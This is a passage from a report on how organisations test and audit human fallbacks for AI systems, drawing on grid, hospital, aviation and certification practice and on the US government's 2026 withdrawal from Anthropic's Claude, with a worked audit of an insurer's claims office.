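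The North American power grid has a narrower enforceable rule. Reliability standard EOP-008 requires the companies that control the grid to conduct an annual test of their plan for losing a control centre, and to run the backup for at least two continuous hours. Auditors check the results, and violations can lead to fines. However, the backup normally has its own computers, so the test mostly shows that operators can restore their tools elsewhere.

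Ukrainian engineers isolated substations by hand during Russian attacks in 2015 and 2016, as iTnews recounts, and this saved the grid. They improvised without a rehearsed plan, and succeeded because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

### Hospitals and downtime procedures

Hospitals get more practice at manual operation than power companies because their systems fail more often. When the electronic health record goes down, staff follow "downtime procedures". They look up patients in a read-only copy of the records, write orders on paper, telephone urgent laboratory results to the ward, and enter everything into the system afterwards. Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh (2014), in *Contingency planning for electronic health record-based care continuity*, surveyed 50 US healthcare institutions. In the previous three years, 96% had experienced an unplanned outage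 and 70% had experienced one lasting more than eight hours.

This experience has not made the procedures dependable. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) examines 76 reports involving downtime, drawn from about 80,000 patient safety reports at a large US health system. Staff did not follow downtime procedures, or had none to follow, in 46% of the 76 reports, and carried them out successfully in only 28%. Nearly half the reports concerned laboratory work, such as handling specimens and results. Staff file safety reports when something goes wrong, so these figures overstate how often procedures fail across all outages, but they do show hospitals failing to carry out fallback procedures that most of them had in writing.

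Long outages do more harm than short ones. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) found that ransomware attacks cut US hospitals' patient volume by roughly a fifth in the first week and raised the death rate among patients already admitted when the attack began. Ransomware can disable scanners and telephones as well as records, so the higher death rate can't be attributed to paper procedures alone.

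To receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, a hospital must run two exercises of its emergency plan a year, one of which must be full-scale or, in some circumstances, a smaller functional exercise. State inspectors or an accreditation body such as the Joint Commission review the evidence, and a hospital that leaves serious failings uncorrected can eventually lose its Medicare funding. But the hospital chooses which emergencies to rehearse, so it can meet the requirement every year with floods and mass casualties and never practise working without its computers.

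The federal SAFER Guides, a set of checklists for the safe use of electronic records, recommend an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year and enough paper forms to last eight hours. Hospitals in Medicare's electronic records programme must declare each year that they have assessed themselves against the guides, but they don't have to follow the recommendations. Neither the guides nor the Medicare condition requires anyone to test whether a particular nurse or doctor can work on paper.

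These arrangements barely cover AI tools. *Recommendations to Ensure Safety of AI in Real-World Clinical Care* (Sittig and Singh, 2024) extends the idea of downtime to AI. It recommends that hospitals give named staff the authority to disable an AI system at any hour, and have procedures for care that has come to depend on it. In 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued guidance on responsible AI with seven elements, including governance, monitoring and training, but working without the AI system is not one of them. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) relayed CI Fortify's advice about practising manual operation, but that advice concerns operational technology, not the software that helps doctors read scans.

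An ordinary downtime drill unintentionally tests how doctors manage without some AI tools, because any tool that runs inside the record system goes down along with the records. However, hospitals often divert ambulances and postpone operations during a long outage. If a hospital withdrew only its scan-reading AI, everything else would keep working and patients would arrive at the normal rate. Radiologists would have to read the normal volume of scans without it, which a downtime drill doesn't rehearse.

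### Aviation

Airlines test each pilot individually. Under US rules, a captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months, and every six months must take either another check or an approved simulator course. First officers must complete a check or simulator training every year. The proficiency check includes an instrument approach that the pilot flies by hand with a simulated failure of one engine. The examiner is a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspector or an FAA-approved check pilot, who usually works for the airline.

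A pilot who fails a proficiency check may not fly for the airline until they pass one. Many large US airlines use an alternative FAA-approved programme with its own schedule. In the European Union, the airline's own proficiency check is valid for six months.

Two accidents in 2009 exposed a gap in this system. On Air France flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. Near Buffalo, New York, the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407 reacted wrongly to a stall warning, and 50 people died. The FAA then required airlines to add hand-flown exercises to simulator training by 2019, including stalls, slow flight and unreliable airspeed readings. Unreliable airspeed readings are the nearest equivalent to an AI system that keeps running but gives wrong answers.

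Research on pilots suggests that tests of manual operation should cover the mental parts of a job as well as the physical ones. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the automation available to them. The pilots' control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments held up fairly well, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Sixteen pilots are too few to settle the matter, and *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) was less reassuring about hand control. Among the 126 airline pilots in that study, recent practice and training mattered more to precise flying than total experience did.

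The twice-yearly sessions alone can't give pilots much practice. Since 2013 the FAA has issued safety alerts encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, but the alerts are not binding. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Airlines must prove that a pilot can pass the check, but much of the practice between checks depends on their own policies.

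Unlike most organisations, an airline already employs the people who would take over if its automation failed. An airliner carries two pilots whether or not the autopilot works, so the airline only needs to keep them in practice at flying manually. The home insurer would first have to hire the handlers it lacks.

### The US government's withdrawal from Anthropic's models

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, traces the order to a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

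It was unclear from the start how long agencies had to stop using Claude. PBS reported that most had to stop immediately, but that the Pentagon had six months because Claude was already embedded in military platforms. FedScoop reported that the six months applied to agencies using the technology at various levels. Its examples of civilian use included analytical reports at the Department of Commerce and a coding pilot at the Idaho National Laboratory.

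Civilian agencies had only a short interruption, at least officially. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the government, removed Anthropic from its platforms on the day of the order. A federal judge in San Francisco paused the ban on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that the judge put the ruling on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal. GSA then restored the models. The government appealed, according to Axios's *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026). By September, Anthropic was extending its offer of Claude to agencies at $1 per user until the end of October, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026).

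The Pentagon's withdrawal went ahead under a separate legal designation, which Anthropic challenged in another court. The San Francisco judge found one designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, 17 former officials asked the Washington court to reconsider (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). An organisation ordered to remove an AI system may therefore also need to be ready to restore it.

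Six months from the president's order would have ended on 27 August. A Pentagon memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order of less than a page. In July its research laboratory gave contractors until 1 August to report where they used Anthropic's products. Five months after the president's order, some contractors were still taking inventory. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor could be using Claude without knowing it.

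The Pentagon also realised how dependent it was on Claude only when the dispute arose. Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fortune (2026) of a "whoa moment" when its leaders realised they might depend on one software provider with no alternative. According to LexisNexis, the March memo offered exemptions for national security operations with "no viable alternative" if the unit submitted a plan for reducing the risk. A unit that applied would be acknowledging in writing that it could not yet do without Claude.

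Estimates of how long it would take to replace the models varied widely. A source close to the defence contractor Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Defence Department users told Capacity that replacement could take up to 18 months, mostly to rebuild connections with other software and check the results. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that recertifying replacements for classified networks would take 12 to 18 months, according to Parameter.

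The Pentagon stopped using Claude in much less time than that. In September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 20 October that the withdrawal had come more than a month after the original deadline. The longer estimates may have been too pessimistic. The Pentagon may also have removed Claude before replacing everything it did, since stopping a system takes less time than recertifying its successor.

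The replacement for Anthropic's tools was probably mostly other AI. On 31 August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The best evidence of people taking work back from AI is Parameter's report that some staff were querying complex datasets by hand in Excel and that software developers were frustrated at losing Anthropic's coding tool. No agency appears to have published how much work its staff took over, or how well they did it.

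This was also an easy test of human skill, because Anthropic had signed its $200 million Pentagon contract only in July 2025 and many of the people who did the work before Claude were presumably still there. After ten years, far fewer of them would remain.

### How the four compare

| Field | Frequency of practice | Who or what is tested | Examiner | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
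| Infrastructure (CI Fortify) | Periodic, with no fixed interval | Isolation of vital systems | The operator, or CISA in a voluntary pilot | No penalty under CI Fortify |
| US hospitals | Emergency exercises twice a year, on a hazard the hospital chooses, plus real outages | The hospital's emergency plan | State inspectors or an accreditation body | Required corrections and, in the extreme, loss of Medicare funding |
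| US airlines | Every six months for captains, yearly for first officers | Each pilot | FAA inspector or FAA-approved check pilot | The pilot cannot fly for the airline until they pass |
| US withdrawal from Claude | No regular practice found, one forced withdrawal | The department's ability to remove a supplier | No outside examiner of manual work | Later deadlines and possible exemptions |

Hospitals probably use their fallback more often than anyone else in the table, and their staff still fail to follow it, so frequent use can't explain why aviation's expectation is the most credible. A more likely reason is that an airline check produces a result for a named person, and a bad result has an immediate and proportionate effect. An airline can take one pilot off the roster the same day, whereas Medicare's ultimate penalty is so drastic that inspectors will hardly use it over a poor downtime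 drill.

The home insurer could copy much of this without a simulator. Twice a year, it could switch off the AI system, give each handler on its emergency rota a batch of old claims with known correct outcomes, and count only the handlers who pass towards the 15 it needs.

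## Who audits a fallback and with what powers

If the home insurer tested its handlers twice a year, someone other than the claims manager would have to check the results, because each handler who fails adds a salary or a month of training to the manager's budget. The insurer could use internal auditors or a certification body, and the insurance supervisor could also intervene.

| | Internal audit | Certification body | Supervisor or its expert |
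|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The board | The organisation | Legislation creates the supervisor, which appoints or approves the expert |
| Who pays | The organisation | The organisation | Usually supervised firms through levies, and the firm under review for an expert |
| What they may demand to see | Normally any record, system or employee | What they need to judge conformity within the certificate's scope | Whatever the supervisor's legal powers cover, including documents and interviews |
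| Who reads the report | The board and management | The organisation, while customers usually see only the certificate | The supervisor, and usually the firm |
| What can follow a bad finding | Management agrees a remedy, or the board accepts the risk | Corrective action, or loss of the certificate | Orders, extra capital, restrictions or fines |

### The new requirement for internal auditors

Internal auditors work at the insurer all year, so they can notice that experienced handlers are leaving and ask to watch next week's exercise. From 30 April 2027, they will also have to apply the Organizational Resilience Topical Requirement, which the IIA issued on 30 April 2026.

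The clause on checking competence covers people in critical roles "in resilience processes", but it is unclear whether that includes claims handlers. The IIA's *组织复原力专项要求用户指南* (2026), the Chinese edition of the final user guide, suggests assessing the people who operate and manage those processes once or twice a year, and mentions courses, conferences and professional certifications. This seems to describe a continuity manager more than a handler. But the insurer can't carry out a manual plan without handlers, so an auditor could reasonably include everyone on the emergency rota. The guide also suggests exercises to find work that only one or a few people can do, which should lead an auditor to the nine handlers fairly quickly.

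The requirement gives a tabletop exercise as an example of how to test a continuity plan. In such an exercise, the claims manager could say that handlers will go back to manual assessment without anyone asking how many of them can do it. An auditor who wants a more demanding test can cite another clause, which calls for periodic stress tests against a range of disruptive events. The guide suggests a full test every quarter or every year, and more often for critical services, but does not require it.

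Auditors check that the organisation keeps an up-to-date list of alternative suppliers. The insurer could meet this requirement by listing a second AI provider. The same clause covers the minimum inventory needed to keep essential operations going. There is no equivalent minimum for people, although the guide says a resilience strategy may include minimum on-site staffing and cross-training.

The requirement is most useful for risks that build slowly. A loss of skill over three years hardly fits ISO 22301's definition of a disruption, but the IIA explicitly counts gradual changes among the risks to resilience and warns that organisations can routinely overlook them. This passage is in the introduction, so it does not itself require auditors to look for deskilling. Auditors must still assess whether the organisation identifies and monitors its resilience risks, and the introduction gives them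 good grounds for treating lost skill as one.

### What weakens the requirement

The requirement applies only when resilience is the subject of an audit or comes up during one. If the insurer's auditors spend the year on fraud and data protection, they may never have to apply it. This limit may matter less than it seems, because resilience is a common audit subject. In a survey cited in the IIA's *Organizational Resilience* (2026), a briefing for boards, 53% of internal auditors placed it among the three topics that take most of their time and effort.

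Auditors can also leave out individual clauses if they record a reason. One acceptable reason in the guide is that the audit department covers different aspects of resilience in rotation, so a check on competence could wait several years. Reviewers of the audit department's quality will later check whether it followed the requirement, but the handlers may have left by then.

A more basic limit is that the requirement's baseline covers only "design and implementation". In auditing, a control is well designed if it would work when people follow it, and implemented if they have introduced it. Whether it keeps working over time is a separate matter, usually called operating effectiveness. An auditor could therefore confirm that the insurer has a sensible annual skills check and carries it out, without reporting that half the handlers failed. Auditors may assess more than the baseline requires,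 and a good auditor would.

The audits in the guide's worked cases are not very demanding either. The auditors read board minutes and budgets, interview managers, sample past incidents and check for evidence of exercises, but they never watch anyone do the work using a fallback. The guide mentions AI only twice, as an example of changing technology and as a tool for monitoring security, so it gives no help with auditing an organisation that depends on AI.

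The requirement adds some value for reversibility, because an auditor who skips the competence clause now has to write down why. However, IIA Nederland (2025), the Dutch institute, replied to the consultation that it doubted the added value and would have preferred guidance.

### Leaving an AI supplier

A separate requirement, the IIA's *Third-Party Topical Requirement* (2025), covers suppliers. It took effect on 15 September 2026, according to IIA Switzerland's *Whitepaper PSFG Topical Requirements* (2026). Under it, auditors assess whether the organisation has a plan for ending its relationship with a supplier. The plan must cover how to terminate and, if necessary, replace the supplier, recover or destroy sensitive data, and revoke the supplier's access to systems and buildings. It does not have to cover how the organisation would take the work back. The requirement also does not apply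 to an AI system that the organisation builds and runs itself.

An auditor could do more with an earlier clause, which covers how the organisation decides whether to use a supplier. That decision includes assessing the resources the organisation needs and has available. When the insurer made that decision, it still employed all 75 handlers. If an auditor had asked then how many people it would need to resume the work, the insurer could have kept some of them practised at it.

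The requirement also extends to subcontractors, starting with those that pose the greatest risk, so an auditor might find that the firm assessing damaged houses has replaced its surveyors with a model. But what auditors can see at another company depends on the contract. APRA found little evidence that financial firms had written audit rights into their contracts for AI. The EU's DORA requires such rights in contracts for critical or important functions.

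### How a certification audit works

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), by the International Accreditation Service, a US accreditation body, summarises the standard's rules on procedure. When the insurer applies, it states which activities it wants certified, which it outsources, and whether it has hired consultants to help with its management system.

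The certification body then decides how long the audit should take. It considers the complexity of the business, its technology, its sites, any outsourcing and the results of earlier audits, and records its reasons. The standard doesn't set a number of days. For quality management audits, accreditation bodies use tables that start from the number of staff. If a certification body did the same for continuity audits, it would spend less time at the insurer after the insurer had replaced most of its handlers, even though the fallback would then be more doubtful.

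Auditors may bring in a technical expert, such as a retired claims handler who can tell whether decisions are sound. The expert must work alongside an auditor, and the expert's hours don't count towards the length of the audit. This stops certification bodies from filling audit time with people who are not auditors, but it also makes a claims expert an extra cost.

The certification body agrees the dates with the client in advance and names the auditors. If the client has a valid objection to an auditor, the certification body changes the team. Clients need some such protection, for example against an auditor who used to work for a competitor. But agreeing the dates in advance lets the insurer put its best handlers on duty that week. Certification bodies can also visit at short notice or unannounced, mainly to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up a suspension.

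TÜV NORD's *Description of the certification procedure* (2026) requires clients to report major changes to their management system and processes as the auditors prepare each surveillance visit. Introducing an AI system to decide claims should count as a major change, and a client would probably report it. The client is less likely to report that two experienced claims handlers retire each year, although after three years these retirements may matter as much as the new system.

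Certification auditors also rely partly on the client's internal auditors. In stage 1, they check whether the client plans and carries out internal audits and management reviews. In stage 2, they examine these again, along with the client's performance against its objectives. If the internal auditors have never looked at manual claims work, the certification auditors start with no evidence about it.

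Every audit report includes a disclaimer that the auditors worked from a sample of the available information. When several offices do the same work, the auditors may visit only some of them. An organization could therefore pass that year's surveillance visit without anyone looking at the claims department's fallback.

### What happens after a nonconformity

ISO/IEC 17021-1 distinguishes major nonconformities, which affect the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, from minor ones, which do not. If the insurer has nine handlers and its plan needs 15, the shortfall should be major, because the insurer cannot deliver the planned service. A missing training record for one competent handler would be minor.

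Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity. For minor ones, it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting them. If it cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. The insurer could probably hire and train six handlers in that time if it started at once. The certification body may verify the correction from documents or, where necessary, by another visit, so the insurer might never have to demonstrate that the new handlers can do the work.

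Auditors must not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or its solution, because they would later be judging their own advice. The insurer therefore chooses the remedy. Since ISO 22301 leaves the choice of fallback to the organisation, the insurer could respond to the missing handlers by rewriting its plan to rely on a second AI provider instead. This would correct the nonconformity but leave the insurer with no human fallback. A new requirement would have to rule out this remedy for the tasks it covers.

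Someone other than the auditors makes the certification decision, which protects against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client. The certification body is still under commercial pressure, since it loses the fee if the client leaves. A client that switches certification bodies can't entirely escape its record, because the new body must obtain evidence of how the client dealt with earlier nonconformities.

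### How many organisations certification reaches

Few organisations hold an ISO 22301 certificate. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 4,595 certificates worldwide, covering 11,387 sites. The United States had 107 certificates. Information security certificates were about 21 times as numerous worldwide, and quality management certificates about 320 times. A clause on AI in the next edition of ISO 22301 would therefore directly affect very few of the organisations that use AI, unless laws or large customers made certification more common.

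The total is approximate. The survey counts only certificates from accredited certification bodies, according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey results published* (2021). ISO's *Strong growth in energy and food management system standards* (2015) warns that the figures also fluctuate with which certification bodies take part each year. In the 2024 survey, certificates for occupational health and safety nearly tripled in a year, which is hard to explain by real growth alone. A change in the continuity figure from one year to the next may therefore mean little.

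Uncertified organisations can pay for an outside review, but many do so rarely. In the Optro survey that Chambers cites, 35% of organisations had had their continuity programme externally validated or audited in the past year. Nearly 60% had gone more than a year without an external review, and 5% had never had an independent one. Even allowing for Optro's commercial interest, the figures suggest that annual certification visits would be an improvement for most of the organisations surveyed.

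### Supervisors and the experts they appoint

A supervisor can demand documents and interviews without the firm's consent, and it can also use an outside expert. Under section 166 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act, the FCA or the PRA can require a report on a firm by a "skilled person", often from an accountancy or consultancy. The regulator either approves the firm's choice of expert or appoints one itself. The firm pays in both cases, but the regulator decides what the expert should examine and receives the report.

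For the home insurer, the regulator could ask the expert to pick 200 old claims, have the handlers decide them without the AI system, and report how long the handlers took and how many claims they got wrong. The insurer could not exclude claims from the scope, as it might for a certificate, or accept the risk and take no further action, as its board might after an internal audit. The regulator would need to check the expert for conflicts of interest, because some firms that do this work also advise insurers on introducing AI.

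Supervisors can't examine every firm this closely. Under the UK's rules on impact tolerances, each firm writes a self-assessment of its compliance, which its board approves and the regulator can ask to see. So the regulator normally starts from the insurer's own account. It orders a review only if something in that account looks wrong, or after a failure.

A cheaper approach is for supervisors to tell internal auditors what to check. Australia's CPS 230 requires a firm's internal auditors to review its continuity plan periodically and assure the board that the plan is credible and that the firm has tested it adequately, with satisfactory results. Unlike the IIA's requirement, it does not let auditors leave continuity out of their programme, and it makes them consider how the tests went. DORA similarly requires internal audits of digital continuity plans by auditors who know enough about technology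 risk.

This makes internal audit the most practical regular check on a bank or insurer, and the supervisor can intervene if the board ignores the findings. Outside regulated industries, nobody has the supervisor's powers, and the board can accept the risk. An internal audit is still useful there, because board members who have read that only nine of 15 handlers are available can't later claim they didn't know.

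Board members also have to understand what they read. APRA found that many boards were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge management on AI, and that they relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations and summaries. They can judge a finding about people more easily than one about a model. In its April letter, APRA also said it was finalising plans for supervising AI risks, including reviews of individual firms and of common themes, and contact with AI suppliers. APRA could add a review of fallbacks to those plans.

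### Who is competent to judge

ISO has separate competence rules for the two kinds of certification auditor most likely to see an AI system. ISO/IEC TS 17021-6 (2014) covers business continuity auditors, who need to know about topics such as impact analysis, continuity strategies and exercises. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI.

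A continuity auditor can therefore be fully qualified without knowing how an AI system fails, and an AI auditor without ever having assessed a recovery exercise. An organisation that wants both certificates can ask for a combined audit, so that at least one team has both kinds of knowledge. For a continuity audit alone, the certification body must still choose a team with the overall competence to meet the audit's objectives. If an insurer decides most claims with AI, that requirement is a good reason to include someone who understands AI.

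Internal auditors have similar gaps. APRA found that many internal audit and risk departments lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly AI agents, automated decisions and code written with AI. Their work often lagged behind the introduction of AI systems. Under the IIA's guide, the head of internal audit may outsource work that the department lacks the knowledge to do, but remains responsible for following the requirement.

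APRA's finding is mainly about auditing AI systems, and auditing a fallback takes less technical skill. An auditor doesn't need to understand a neural network to find out how many handlers can decide a claim, but does need someone who can recognise a good decision. Some knowledge of AI still helps the auditor find hidden dependencies and choose realistic failures to rehearse. Audit departments that aren't yet ready to assess models could therefore start with fallbacks.

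APRA also criticised firms for checking AI at single points in time and from samples, which it considers ill suited to models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few firms monitored their models continuously. A supplier can change a model overnight, so last month's audit may not apply to the model now in use. Human skill probably fades more slowly, so a test every six months is more defensible for handlers than for the model. Staffing and access to data can change much faster than skill. Three handlers may resign the week after a successful exercise, so the insurer should report the number of available handlers every month instead of waiting for the next audit.

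### Auditors who use AI themselves

Auditors are starting to depend on AI as well. Optro, for example, describes its audit and risk software as an "agentic system of action". Such a tool can read every training record and exercise report in minutes, so auditors no longer need to sample the documents. But it doesn't reduce the cost of watching a handler at work. An audit department under pressure to save money may therefore read more documents and watch fewer people, even though a human fallback is a control that auditors need to see in use.

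If the audit tool and the claims system use the same underlying model, the tool may accept the claims system's misreading of a policy. If the insurer has to stop using that model, the auditors could also lose their tool just when the board wants to know whether the fallback is working. An audit department that relies on AI to examine fallbacks therefore needs its own fallback.

Auditors could also mark the handlers' tests wrongly if they use the AI system's original decisions as the answer key, which is the quickest way to get one for 200 old claims. Handlers would then lose marks for correctly rejecting the system's mistakes, and would score well if they had learned to decide as it does. Experienced people who have not seen the system's decisions would have to prepare the key instead, which is possible only while the insurer still employs such people or can hire them from elsewhere.

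## What auditors can inspect and what it proves

If an auditor asks a claims manager whether people could take over from the AI system, the manager will nearly always say yes. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the US. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, does not allow auditors to conclude that a control works from questions to a company's staff alone. Evidence that auditors obtain directly counts for more than second-hand evidence, and more weak evidence does not make up for its weakness, so interviewing more staff adds little. These rules cover financial statements, and nobody has to apply them to a fallback for an AI system, but the same reasoning applies.

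PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 13* (2010) ranks four ways of testing a control, from least to most evidence: asking about it, watching it, inspecting its records, and performing it again independently. For a manual fallback, watching should rank above inspecting records. Records are better evidence for a routine control such as invoice approval, because a company approves invoices thousands of times a year and records each one, while an auditor who watches sees only one afternoon. A manual fallback may not have run at all this year, so its records mostly show what people intended to do.

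Under the same standard, auditors should not infer that a control works from the absence of errors. Similarly, three years without an outage is not evidence that a claims office could cope with one.

### Seven kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest and assumes that nobody has invented the records.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What the auditor asks for | How it can mislead | Cross-check |
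|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Someone decided how people would take over | The current plan, its approval and its revision history | It describes products, screens or staff that no longer exist | Have a member of staff decide a recent case using only the plan |
| Inventory of AI dependencies | The organisation knows about the AI on the list | The list, with owners, suppliers and model versions | It omits AI that nobody recorded | Start from invoices, contracts and real cases instead of the list |
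| Rosters and training records | Named people exist and attended a course | The rota, and the date each person last worked without AI | Attendance is not skill, and two plans may rely on the same person | Compare the rota with payroll, leave and other departments' plans |
| System settings | Work can go to people instead of the AI system | A demonstration of the bypass, with logs | Later steps may still need the AI system | Send one case through the bypass and follow it to payment |
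| Tabletop minutes | Managers have discussed their roles | The scenario, attendance, decisions and follow-up | Participants assume capacity that they don't have | Ask for the number behind each assumption |
| Timed simulation | Particular people can decide test cases at a measured speed and accuracy | Raw times, the cases, the answer key and the names of those left out | Easy cases, the best staff and no interruptions | The auditor picks the people and the cases |
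| Live period without AI | People delivered a measured level of service on real work | Case counts, errors, complaints and logs of AI use | A quiet day, extra staff, or staff using another AI tool | Compare volume and staffing with an ordinary day |

Managers usually sign plans to show they have reviewed them. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a body for US public company auditors, warns that checking for a sign-off gives "little or no evidence by itself" that a review was effective. The auditor has to find out what the reviewer did. If a plan went through four annual reviews unchanged while the AI system took over most of the work, the reviewers are unlikely to have read it closely.

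An inventory of AI systems is difficult to audit because the auditor is looking for what it leaves out. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, describes the same problem for unpaid bills. Auditors can't find purchases that a company left off its books by sampling the recorded ones, so they look at later payments instead. To find unlisted AI, an auditor could follow ten cases from arrival to payment and note every system involved, or search the invoices for software missing from the inventory.

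Many organisations will at least have a list, since the IIA expects internal auditors to assess whether the organisation has inventoried the hardware, software and services it would need in a crisis. In the Risk and Resilience Hub article, Varela suggests adding a rating of how far the organisation can trust each AI system's outputs, which would help an auditor decide where to look first.

Most training records would be improved by a measure that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses for nuclear plants. A plant counts the people in key emergency positions who have taken part in a drill, an exercise or a real event in the past eight quarters, and divides by the total number of those positions (NRC, 2020). If only ten of a claims office's 40 staff had decided cases without AI in the past two years, its figure would be 25%, even if all 40 had completed their training courses. But the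 measure only counts participation, so a person who did badly in a drill raises it as much as one who did well.

The draft Institute of Internal Auditors' *Organizational Resilience Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025) suggests that organisations validate their recovery times for critical data by restoring the data. It doesn't suggest a similar practical test for minimum staffing or cross-training.

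The minutes of a tabletop exercise are worth reading for the problems they record. If six managers discussed the loss of the claims system for two hours and found nothing to fix, the scenario was too easy or nobody asked for numbers.

A live period ranks highest because it includes what simulations leave out, such as ringing telephones, expired passwords and customers who send the wrong form. But simulations measure accuracy better, because an auditor can build one from old cases whose correct outcomes are known, while those of live cases are not yet known. An organisation that can run both should use the simulation to test how well its people decide and the live period to test whether they can deliver the service.

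### Auditing the claims office

The claims office's stated manual capacity is 800 of its 2,000 daily cases, from 40 staff at 20 cases each. This is below the office's own minimum, which an auditor should report separately. Testing whether the 800 is real requires more:

- Documents: the plan and manual, the rota, the leave calendar, any other plan that names the same people, the rule for choosing urgent cases, and the written authority to suspend the AI system.
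- Data: a year of daily case counts by type, the number of cases each person has decided without AI and how long each took, a list of working log-ins that do not depend on the AI system, resignations since the last test, and the original timings behind the figure of 20.
- Observations: staff opening case files with the AI system disconnected, a timed batch of old cases with known answers, a shift of real cases, and the manager on call deciding whether to suspend the system.

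The whole claim rests on the original timings. Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, auditors test the accuracy and completeness of a company's own figures before relying on them. If the figure of 20 comes from the last year before automation, it reflects different products and people who did the work every day.

For the live test, the auditor picks an ordinary Tuesday and tells only the head of the office, the evening before. The next morning, the office assigns 800 randomly chosen new cases to the staff on the rota, who must decide them without the AI system. The system decides the other 1,200 as usual and takes back any cases the staff have not finished by evening, so the test delays customers by at most a day. Two experienced reviewers from outside the office, who have not seen the AI system's answers, then check 100 of the staff's decisions, chosen at random.

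Suppose 33 of the 40 are at work that day. Three of them can't open the case files without the AI system. The remaining 30 decide 16 cases each, or 480 in all, and the reviewers find 12 errors in their sample. After a document review alone, the auditor could have written:

> The office has an approved plan for manual working, revised in March, and a rota of 40 staff who have all completed this year's training. At the planned rate of 20 cases each, they can decide 800 cases a day. The records support the stated capacity.

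After the live test, the finding becomes:

The office decided 480 of the 800 cases assigned to staff. Seven of the 40 people on the rota were absent, three could not open the files, and the rest averaged 16 cases instead of 20. Twelve of 100 sampled decisions were wrong, so about 420 of the 480 were correct. The test does not support the stated capacity of 800 cases.

The first finding describes the records accurately, but its multiplication wrongly assumes that everyone on the rota will be at a desk and working at full speed. The live test also splits the shortfall of 320 cases into parts that the office can fix separately, with 140 due to absence, 60 to missing access and 120 to slower work. The office could name deputies for absent staff and repair the log-ins within a week, but staff would need practice to regain their speed.

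The test may overstate how well staff would cope without the AI system, because the system kept running for the other 1,200 cases. If it also sorts incoming cases or feeds data to a shared screen, the staff had help they would lose in a real withdrawal. The office therefore also needs to work for an occasional hour with the system disconnected.

### What a run of clean drills proves

Suppose the office fixes these problems and then passes four quarterly drills in a row. If p is the chance that the fallback fails on any one occasion, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the 95% upper bound the value of p at which a clean run would still happen one time in 20. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

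Upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean drills in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

A fallback that failed half the time would still pass four drills in a row one time in 16, so four clean drills alone can't rule out a failure rate that high. At one drill a quarter, it would take nearly 15 years to reach 59 clean drills. By then the staff, the products and the AI system would have changed so much that the early drills would be little evidence of how the fallback works now.

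An office learns much more from four drills if it records how many cases people decided instead of a pass or a fail. If the pass mark is 600 cases and the results are 790, 810, 805 and 795, the auditor has good reason to expect the next result to be well above 600, provided conditions stay similar. If the results are 605, 640, 601 and 790, the office has still passed all four drills, but it could easily fail the next one.

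The formula also applies to individual decisions, and one drill supplies hundreds of them. If an auditor draws 59 decisions at random from a day's work and finds no errors, the error rate that day was very probably below 5%. With one error, the auditor would need a sample of 93 to reach the same conclusion. A single day can therefore provide strong evidence about accuracy on that day, but almost none about how often the whole arrangement would fail.

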